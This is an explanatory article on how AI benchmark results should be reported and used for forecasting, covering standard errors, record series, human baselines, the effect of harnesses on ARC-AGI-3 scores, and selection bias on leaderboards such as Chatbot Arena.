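# Reporting the best AI score, its history and human performance on a benchmark, and using them to forecast

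## What a benchmark score is and what a report on it should contain

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Researchers publish the results, usually as percentages. Companies quote the scores when they release a model, regulators draw on them, and forecasters extrapolate from them to estimate when AI will be able to do some kind of work. The score alone is a poor basis for any of these uses. To judge how close a benchmark is to being solved, a reader also needs the scores of earlier systems, the scores of people who took the same test, and the highest score the test allows.

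*BetterBench*, a 2024 review of benchmark quality by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, uses a definition that requires a community of researchers to have adopted the dataset and metric as a shared way of comparing methods. This requirement matters for forecasting because a test that nobody else uses has no history of scores to extrapolate.

### From answers to a score

GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, is a simple case. The evaluator sends the model a question with four options and asks for a letter. A program picks the letter out of the reply and compares it with the answer key. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the average over all questions is the accuracy. On a test of 200 questions, 160 right answers give an accuracy of 80%.

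Agent tasks need a more complex setup. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, the evaluator gives the model a copy of a real software project and a description of a bug. The model reads and edits files, runs programs and checks their output until it stops or uses up its budget. A program then runs the project's tests, and the task counts as solved only if they pass. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The same model can score differently in a different harness, so an agent score measures the model and harness together.

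Some agent tasks are now very long. In MirrorCode, which the research group Epoch AI built with the evaluation organisation METR, models work for up to weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) gave the best score as 56%.

Evaluators also choose the scoring rule, which can change the score. Suppose a model solves each task in a benchmark half of the time. An evaluator who averages over attempts reports 50%. One who allows three attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds (a rule called pass@3) reports 87.5%, since all three fail only one time in eight. Both numbers are correct, so *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to state the rule along with the result. This guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States,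 Britain and the European Union.

The same guide warns that automatic marking pushes evaluators towards abilities that a machine can mark easily, which may not be the abilities they care about. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) gives a recent example of the difference between the two. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmark results.

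### The reference points

The floor is the score guessing would earn, which is 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options and practically zero on software repair tasks. The ceiling is the highest score a faultless test-taker could get. It is below 100% when the benchmark contains errors, because a correct answer is scored as wrong if the answer key is wrong. A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks.

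The state of the art is the best score so far under stated conditions, and the record series is the dated sequence of scores that each set a new state of the art. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score too close to the ceiling for the test to distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found no agreed working definition of saturation and proposed an index for it in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*.

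### How much of a score is chance

A model that gets 160 of 200 questions right would probably have got 157 or 164 on another 200 of the same kind. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. A single answer, marked 0 or 1, has variance $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the accuracy. Averaging over $n$ independent answers divides the variance by $n$, and the square root turns it back into the units of the score:

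$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on 200 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 200} \approx 0.028$, or about 2.8 percentage points. Measured scores fall within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so this score is compatible with a true accuracy from about 74% to 86%.

The standard error shrinks slowly as the test grows. At 80% accuracy, it is 7.3 points on 30 questions, 1.4 points on 800, and half a point on 6,400. *BetterBench* repeats the advice that a benchmark should reliably detect an improvement of 1%, but few tests of a few hundred questions can come near that. Holding out questions is good practice, but it increases the error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, tuning prompts and settings on most of the questions and keeping 20% to 30% for the final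 score. If a 200-question test keeps a quarter of its questions, the final score is based on 50, and the standard error at 80% accuracy doubles to 5.7 points.

The formula covers chance differences in which questions were on the test and between individual runs. It doesn't account for faulty answer keys, questions that leaked into the training data or a badly worded prompt. It also assumes that questions are independent, which is false when, for example, ten of them are about the same passage. And it overstates the uncertainty in a comparison between two models that took the same test, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. Evaluators can recover some of that precision with a fuller statistical model. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimated the difficulty of each question along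 with the ability of each model, using 22 language models and three benchmarks. This measured the uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods do.

### Why "the best model scores 74%" settles nothing

The table gives three invented histories for a four-option test of 200 questions on which the best model scores 74%. The last column gives the share of the usable range, from floor to ceiling, that the best model covers: $(s - \text{floor}) / (\text{ceiling} - \text{floor})$, where $s$ is the model's score and the floor is 25%.

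| History | Best score a year ago | Experts' average | Ceiling | Usable range covered, a year ago and now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast climb | 30% | 70% | 98% | 7%, 67% |
| Stall | 72% | 95% | 98% | 64%, 67% |
| Exhausted test | 72% | 73% | 76% | 92%, 96% |

In the fast climb, the model has already passed the average expert, and a forecaster should expect the benchmark to be close to solved within a year or so. In the stall, the score rose only two points in a year. The standard error at 74% on 200 questions is 3.1 points, so there may have been no progress. Experts are also still 21 points ahead.

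On the exhausted test, the same two-point gain has the opposite meaning. Scores are flat because almost a quarter of the questions are faulty and the model already gets nearly all the rest right. Next year's score is easy to predict (about 76%), but the prediction is of little use because a much better model would get about the same score. A reader who sees only the 74% can't tell which of these situations applies.

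### The fields of a useful report

A report on a benchmark should include every piece of information that distinguishes those histories, as well as uncertainty and cost, which are not in the table.

- The best score, with its date and conditions. The conditions include the exact model version, the harness, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, who ran the test and how much reasoning the model was set to do. The company that serves the model belongs here as well, because providers may run the same model with a shorter memory or with coarser numbers to save money. So does the exact test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, trace the statement that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to a particular version, MATH-500, in the results of one tracker, Artificial Analysis.
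- The record series, with a date for every entry.
- The distribution of human scores, with a description of who took the test and under what conditions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, note that some model reports claim results "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.
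- The floor and the ceiling.
- The uncertainty, as a standard error or an interval, with the number of questions and of runs.
- The cost of the run. More reasoning generally buys a higher score, but in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) the summary of the experiments so far is that gains are logarithmic at best, which means that each further step of the same size multiplies the bill. A record at a hundred times last year's cost is a different kind of progress from a record at the same cost.

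Epoch AI publishes a table that is a good example of how to report the record series. It covers the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability scale fitted to scores from many benchmarks, and gives a release date and a 90% interval for every entry. OpenAI's o1 set a record of 142.7 in December 2024 (interval 140.9 to 143.7), and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed with 144.6 in March 2025 (interval 142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so someone fitting a trend should treat that increase as less certain than the scores alone suggest.

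Dates also matter because a best score from last spring is probably out of date. GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but as of July 2026 no later model had led for much more than three months.

### How people came to keep the records

At first, enthusiasts and researchers kept records for single fields. The Swedish Computer Chess Association had a history of chess programs, and Rodrigo Benenson collected results in image recognition. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, brought these and other collections together in a public notebook, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017). The notebook divided the field into problems and listed the metrics for each one, often several, though some problems had none yet. Under each metric it listed scores by particular teams or programs at particular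 times, which is effectively a record series.

They also tagged problems according to whether most capable humans can do them, only the very best humans or human organisations can, or neither can yet. They called comparison with humans "a very arbitrary standard, but one we're familiar with". For some metrics they had a human score, such as 99% for telling instrumental pieces from songs.

Several entries in the project, which was active only during 2017, show why a score should be reported with its test conditions. Systems had solved bAbI, a set of simple reading-comprehension tasks, when they could train on 10,000 examples per task, but not when they had only 1,000. Eckersley and Nasser warned that scores in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, were not stable because the questions changed every year. They suggested also giving each year's questions to the best entrants from earlier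 years.

Papers with Code did the same job on a much larger scale. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018 as a free site that linked research papers to their code, datasets and benchmark results, and anyone could contribute. Facebook (now Meta) bought it in December 2019 and, according to Coursera, closed it on July 24, 2025. The next day Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a partnership with Meta to replace it. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), the old address later redirected to a list of trending papers without the leaderboards. Codesota offers itself as a successor, so it has an interest in the story. One contributor, Arnaud, reported in *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration* having received no notice and being unable to find the datasets uploaded to the old site. Volunteers saved a copy of much of the data, including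 evaluation tables, in the *paperswithcode Archive* on Hugging Face.

In May 2026 Niels Rogge of Hugging Face launched a revival of Papers with Code at a new address. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Rogge, 2026) reported about 3,000 evaluations after a week, and a later post, *Reviving Papers with Code*, lists harness reports for coding-agent benchmarks among the site's features. Other trackers had developed in the meantime. Epoch AI relaunched its Benchmarking Hub in early 2025 and began tracking 22 more benchmarks in June and early July 2026. Stanford HAI's annual report, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), covers GPQA, SWE-bench and many other benchmarks.

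The trackers depend on what companies choose to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, argue that press releases and company blogs now largely define the state of the art, as peer-reviewed papers once did. They found that 11 developers highlighted 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases in 2025. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release. For most of them, the announcements alone are therefore not enough to trace the record score across companies over time. GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, is one of the few in wide use.

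### What benchmarks and reports leave out

*BetterBench* (Reuel et al., 2024), the best-known assessment of benchmark quality, scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria, which include floors and ceilings, random performance and human performance. For 14 of the 24, the developers had neither run the same model several times nor reported any uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy script for replicating the original results, and another four had a script that covered only some of those results. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that almost every developer quoted at the time, came last with a weighted average of 5.5 out of 15, while GPQA got 11.0. These overall grades are less useful than the counts because all the criteria carry equal weight, so a missing contact address lowers the grade as much as a missing error bar.

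Two years later, the reporting of results looks no better. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel and colleagues) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, partly from *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a shared format and repository for such results. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, most often the limit on output length or the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers gave none. Some settings may be missing because of how the results were collected, since some were scraped from leaderboards, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the gaps.

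For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score, so readers can rarely check one source against another. Of the 181 groups of results where different organisations had measured the same thing, 94 disagreed by more than the 5% threshold. Chance explains some of these disagreements. On a 200-question test at 80% accuracy, two runs of the same model would differ by more than five points at most about one time in five. The observed rate of about half is well above that, but shorter tests would produce more disagreement by chance, and the audit did not adjust for test length.

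In response, several groups have written reporting standards. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM in consultation with 23 experts, and it covers most of the fields above: the number of questions, the exact model version, the uncertainty and number of runs, and the human sample and how the researchers recruited it. NIST published a draft on automated benchmark tests in January 2026. The announcement inviting comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists reporting as one of the draft's three main parts. In its July 2026 guide, the international network builds on that draft and asks for standard errors or intervals, the model version and the reasoning setting.

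Unusually, STREAM also asks developers for predictions about near-term performance. But its checklist has no item for the scores of earlier models, and a prediction is hard to assess without them. A developer could meet the standard in full, and a forecaster would still have to compile the series of record scores from the trackers.

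## How the best current score is established

Each entry in a record series is a model's score in a particular harness, with a particular reasoning setting, budget and number of attempts. Changing any of these can move the record, sometimes by more than the difference between two generations of models. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and contests. Several models now have two scores on it, from two harnesses, about 30 to 50 points apart.

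### The games and the scoring rule

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by trying. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The foundation made 25 games public and keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition. It deliberately made the public games easier.

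The score measures how few actions the player needs. For each level $l$ that a model completes, the evaluator compares the model's number of actions, $a_l$, with a human baseline, $h_l$. This is the number of actions taken by roughly the middle-ranked player among the first-time players who finished the level:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. The cap of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score.

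Later levels weigh more. In a game with five levels, level 1 counts for 1/15 of the score and level 5 for 1/3. A model that finishes only the first three levels can get at most 6/15, or 40%, however few actions it used. The benchmark score is the average over all games. A model that won every game with about 1.4 times the baseline number of actions would score about 50%, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model won half of the games.

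### One model, two scores

On September 3, 2026, the foundation published two results for OpenAI's newest model on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $18,817 (about $342 per game) compared with $26,098 (about $475 per game).

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter uses the developer's own interface, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

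OpenAI had complained about this in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports, based on the logs, that the harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so the model could see what it had done but not the plan behind it. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids fit within that limit. People need about 50 moves for one level of the public game vc33, so the harness could delete the start of a level before a model reached the end.

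OpenAI then reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported a score only for the two settings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but the foundation's own runs in September also found a large effect in the same direction.

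Constantin (2026) overstates the case in the title *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol got 38.3% on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra got 99.9% on the harder ones. In the standard harness, Sol got 7.8% on the semi-private games and Astra got 62.7%. Astra, the newer model, did much better in both setups. But Constantin is right to object to the comparison that most of the press ran, 99.9% against 7.8%, because it also credits the model with the effect of retained reasoning and compaction.

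Harnesses built for this kind of game have an even larger effect. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one called Schema. It has the model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against the game so far, and use it to plan its moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The same model has therefore scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same 25 games.

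The last of these is less reliable, because Zeng and colleagues ran the test themselves and anyone can study the public games while building a harness. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on these games by replaying human moves, to show that a public-set score proves little. But academic groups have few alternatives. *Schema* (2026), a paper on the same harness, notes that the other two sets are not available for general academic use.

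Results from the foundation's 2026 contest are harder to dismiss, because contestants can't see the test games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, using a compressed open-weight model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. The model's harness let it keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The score is higher than GPT-6 Astra's in the standard harness, although the games were not the same.

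### Effort, budget and attempts

Most current models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra at several of these effort settings, with these results for the top four:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
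| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

Raising effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points in the standard harness. In the adapter it adds practically nothing, and the model scores 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, according to Constantin. This is partly because scores so close to 100% have little room to rise. Still, nobody could have predicted the effect in one harness from the effect in the other, so a report has to give the whole combination of settings and can't treat each one as a separate correction.

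Here the maximum reasoning setting was the cheapest, because a model that reasons more needs fewer moves and the evaluator pays for every call. More reasoning usually costs more, as it did on ARC-AGI-1, an older test by the same designers that had no games. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, on the results of OpenAI's o3, which scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. The score rose by about 1.6 points for each doubling of computing power.

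A spending limit can lower a score directly. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, evaluators mark tasks as incorrect if a model did not produce full output for them, and the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. GPT-6 Astra cost more than that in both harnesses, but ARC Prize still announced both scores as records, so readers can't assume that every system on the leaderboard had the same budget.

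The evaluator also stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since finishing that slowly would earn at most 4%. That is true for the level itself, but the rule probably hurts slow learners more than the paper suggests, because the levels come in sequence. A model stopped on level 2 also loses any chance at the later levels, which count for more.

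Extra attempts raise a score when the evaluator keeps the best result, as with pass@3. Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which their first model scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the higher score for each game. The rerun rule is public and applies equally to all games, so the result isn't misleading to anyone who reads the method, but it isn't comparable with the score of a single run.

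### Two record series

The foundation's records on the semi-private games differ greatly by harness. The standard series begins with the launch scores in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored lower, at 0.43% and 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Opus 4.8 set the first new record around June 1 (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the July record.

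*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the latest results, which the foundation released on December 4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported that score on November 18.

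| Date (2026) | Record, standard harness | Record, provider adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (max), 0.5% | | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| About June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8, 1.5% | | ARC Prize |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (max), 7.8% | | Zeng and colleagues |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 (high), 30.2% | | ARC Prize |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra (max), 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra (high), 99.9% | ARC Prize |
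| By November 18 | | GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% | TecStudio |
| By December 4 | Claude Fable 5.2, 81.2% | | Faisal |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% may also have been the standard record for a short time, but Faisal gives no test dates.

In the standard series, every model failed the test in spring, but by December the best score was about four-fifths of the maximum, 19 points short. The adapter series has almost no history. The foundation called the adapter "new" in its post announcing the GPT-6 Astra scores (reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus, 2026). The first score in that series was already at the top of the scale, so it doesn't show how fast models got there.

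Taking the highest score at each date, regardless of harness, gives 30.2% on July 24 and 99.9% on September 3, a gain of 70 points in 41 days. The standard harness accounts for 32 of those points. The choice of harness can also determine the answer to a forecasting question. The answer to "When will a model score 90% on ARC-AGI-3?" was September 2026 with an adapter, but no model had reached that score without one by early December.

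Even the standard series has a break in it. ARC Prize announced a new system prompt, the standing instruction that every model receives, along with the score for Opus 4.8. The new prompt explicitly invited models to carry information forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000. Some of the rise from 0.5% to 1.5% may be due to the prompt, but the later jumps are far too big for it to matter much.

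The choice of games can mislead in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games with 30.2% for Opus 5 on the harder semi-private ones. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol got 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the set of games alone can change a score by a factor of 1.7. The comparison doesn't establish which model was better.

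### Which harness should count

The foundation wants a common harness because it aims to measure how well a general system copes with something new. If engineers may adapt the harness to the benchmark, part of the score reflects their ingenuity. The foundation also had evidence that such gains don't carry over. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the whole public set. One of them raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

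*ARC-AGI-3* adds that developers tend to build the best general ideas into their models. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a prompting technique used by outsiders and later became part of the models. If that continues, scores from a plain harness will also show the improvement, but somewhat later.

The argument for using the developer's own harness is that a model learns during training to work with certain kinds of memory, which its users also get, so a test without that memory measures a system that nobody uses. A common harness may also suit one company's model and handicap another's. According to The Decoder, one dispute in July was over whether the foundation had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

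In his answer to OpenAI, Chollet conceded that general settings are acceptable if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He still ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He admitted that allowing these general settings creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but accepted it as long as they report the settings and the cost clearly. The foundation has published both kinds of score since September.

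This seems the right policy. A forecaster should use the best score with any general-purpose harness to judge whether AI can do a task at all, and scores from a fixed harness to measure progress over time, since otherwise an improvement in software looks like an improvement in models. The standard score is a poor basis for ranking companies, though. An adapter raises the score of GPT-6.2 Astra by 30 points and that of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon by 48, from 49.8% to 97.5%. Faisal gives no adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2, so these results don't show whether it leads in the standard harness because it is a better model or because it works better with a poor memory.

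The lead may also be smaller than it appears. Each game is scored between 0 and 1, and such scores vary most when every game is all or nothing, so the standard error formula for all-or-nothing scores gives an upper limit. With 55 games, that limit is 5.3 points for Fable 5.2 and 6.2 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is up to 8 points, and the observed difference is 11. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both models played the same games, but an 11-point lead on 55 games isn't conclusive.

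### Why the best of many scores is too high

The highest of many measured scores will on average be too high, even if nobody cheats. Each measured score is the model's true accuracy plus an error, and the model at the top of a leaderboard is likely to be there partly because its error was positive.

Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each takes a test of 200 questions. The standard error is 2.8 points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the expected value of the highest score is

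$$E[\max] = s + c_n \times SE$$

Here $s$ is the true accuracy and $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 20 models, the best score should be about $80 + 1.87 \times 2.8 \approx 85\%$. The record would be five points above the typical model, although all 20 are equally good. On a fresh test, the winner's expected score would be 80%.

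Independent errors would require each model to get its own random set of questions. In practice all 20 answer the same ones, and this makes the effect smaller. Part of each model's error comes from the questions, which may happen to be harder or easier than usual, and this part is common to all of them if they find the same questions hard. It moves the whole leaderboard up or down without helping any one model to win. Only the rest of the error, which differs between models, can produce a lucky winner. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' errors, the expected maximum becomes

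$$E[\max] = s + c_n \times SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.5 the expected best score is 83.7%, and at 0.8 it is 82.4%. The shared error remains, so the whole leaderboard may still be off by two or three points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

The bias also shrinks when one model is far ahead, because it would rank first even without luck. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the previous standard record on ARC-AGI-3, so chance can explain very little of that gain. The bias is a problem when many models score within a few points of each other, as they do on most benchmarks approaching saturation.

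Reporting the best of several settings can overstate a score, just as reporting the best of several models can. GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores from medium to maximum effort were 98.4%, 99.9%, 98.4% and 98.6%. There is no obvious reason for "high" effort to beat both higher settings, so its lead is probably luck, and the average of 98.8% is a fairer estimate than the 99.9% in the headlines. The difference here is only about a point, but it could be much larger on a contest leaderboard that allows repeated submissions. According to Faisal, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions in the two ARC Prize contests of 2026, or nearly 12 per team.

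Held-out questions avoid this bias too, if the evaluator scores only the chosen model and settings on them. Contest organisers who decide the prizes on hidden tasks do roughly this. Publishing the average of several runs also helps. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a study of harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, reports average scores and costs over repeated runs, lists the individual runs in an appendix, and warns that a difference between two averages does not by itself establish statistical significance.

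### Private testing and selective disclosure

The bias is worse when readers can't see how many scores the best one was chosen from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem on Chatbot Arena, where people enter a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site rates each model from these votes. The study found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and have only the one they chose appear on the public leaderboard. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

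If 27 versions were equally good, the highest-scoring one would on average score about two standard errors above its true rating. An outsider who saw only that score could not correct for this, because the correction depends on the number of versions.

Singh and colleagues also found that companies got very unequal amounts of data from the site. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In one of their experiments, adding such data to the training mix more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar requests. Unlike lucky selection, training on this data makes a model better at what Arena users ask for, though perhaps not at much else. Singh and colleagues recommended that the operators limit the number of private versions and stop companies from withdrawing scores.

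LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the study contained factual errors and that its simulation of the selection effect was flawed because it treated all versions as equally good, so that any difference between them had to be luck. If some versions are better, a company that releases the best one deserves the higher rating. LMArena also pointed out that its policy is to publish ratings only for models the public can use, which prevents a company from reporting the highest number it saw in testing.

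The first objection is correct up to a point. The formula above gives the bias for equal models, and real differences between versions reduce it. But they don't eliminate it unless one version is clearly ahead, and 27 versions of the same model are likely to be close. Votes after the release should also gradually correct a lucky start. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because earlier that month LMArena itself had said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model near the top of the leaderboard was customised to appeal to voters. The model Meta had released was a different version.

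### How far the published record lags behind

A published record covers only systems that someone has tested and reported on, and better ones usually exist already because companies finish and test models before releasing them. The foundation published GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day, so it must have had access earlier. Companies sometimes announce scores before a model's release. OpenAI announced o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 but did not release o3 to the public until the following April. The date given for a record can therefore be that of the test, the announcement or the release, and a forecaster should use the same one throughout.

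A model can also score below its ability when testing is rushed. The foundation had so little time with Claude Opus 5 that it tested the model on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort, not maximum. The resulting 30.2% was still a record, but GPT-6 Astra scored eight points higher at maximum effort than at high effort in the standard harness.

The longest delays may come from the harness. When OpenAI changed the two settings in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled without any change to the model. Schema raised it to 95% the same month. Taking the official 13.3% as the model's limit on those games would have been wrong by a factor of seven.

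## How human baselines are measured

A human baseline comes from testing people, and the design of the test can change the score a great deal. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 100 people answer questions about images online under four viewing conditions. Participants averaged 66.9% when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second.

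A benchmark developer would not limit people to 80 milliseconds by accident, so differences in practice are probably smaller than these 14 points. But even with unlimited viewing time, participants scored five points lower when the question came after the image, and a developer could easily use that order without reporting it.

Most developers leave such details out. Kang and colleagues checked the papers that introduced 101 benchmarks of this kind. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit. Some of these studies may have been careful, but a reader can't tell which.

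Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reached a similar verdict on baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most current AI products use. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "super-human" performance. They reviewed 115 published baselines against a checklist of recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline. They derived the recommendations from a meta-review of the literature on measurement theory, which deals with how to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as ability, and on AI evaluation. Researchers can also use the checklist to plan a new study.

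### Choosing and recruiting people

A study must first choose the population that its score should describe. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a sample of all ages and health conditions would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so AI would reach "human level" sooner. A sample of doctoral students would raise the score on most academic tests. Each population can be a sensible choice, but a forecast of when AI will match "humans" depends on which one is used.

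Researchers rarely get a random sample of the population they want to study. Many recruit on Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, websites where people do small tasks for pay, and admit only workers with a good record. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) admitted only workers whose clients had approved at least 80% of their earlier submissions, and took its 424 participants from a pool with experience in testing AI. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), an experiment on route choice, the threshold was 95%. These filters remove careless workers, which raises the score above what the general public would get.

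Colleagues are the easiest people to recruit, but *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter et al., 2022) advises against testing members of the research team, because they have fixed ideas about how to do the task. It also mentions a 2015 claim that a program had surpassed people at classifying images. The program had been compared with a single human annotator.

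A newer problem is that chatbots write some of the "human" answers. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They found these signs in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The survey asked for opinions about drones, and they could not confirm who had used AI, so the rates on a benchmark could be quite different. But the gap is so large that a new baseline from Mechanical Turk needs strong evidence that people wrote the answers.

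If participants in a human baseline use chatbots, their scores move closer to the chatbots' scores. On a test where chatbots do better than people, this makes the baseline too high and the model's lead look too small.

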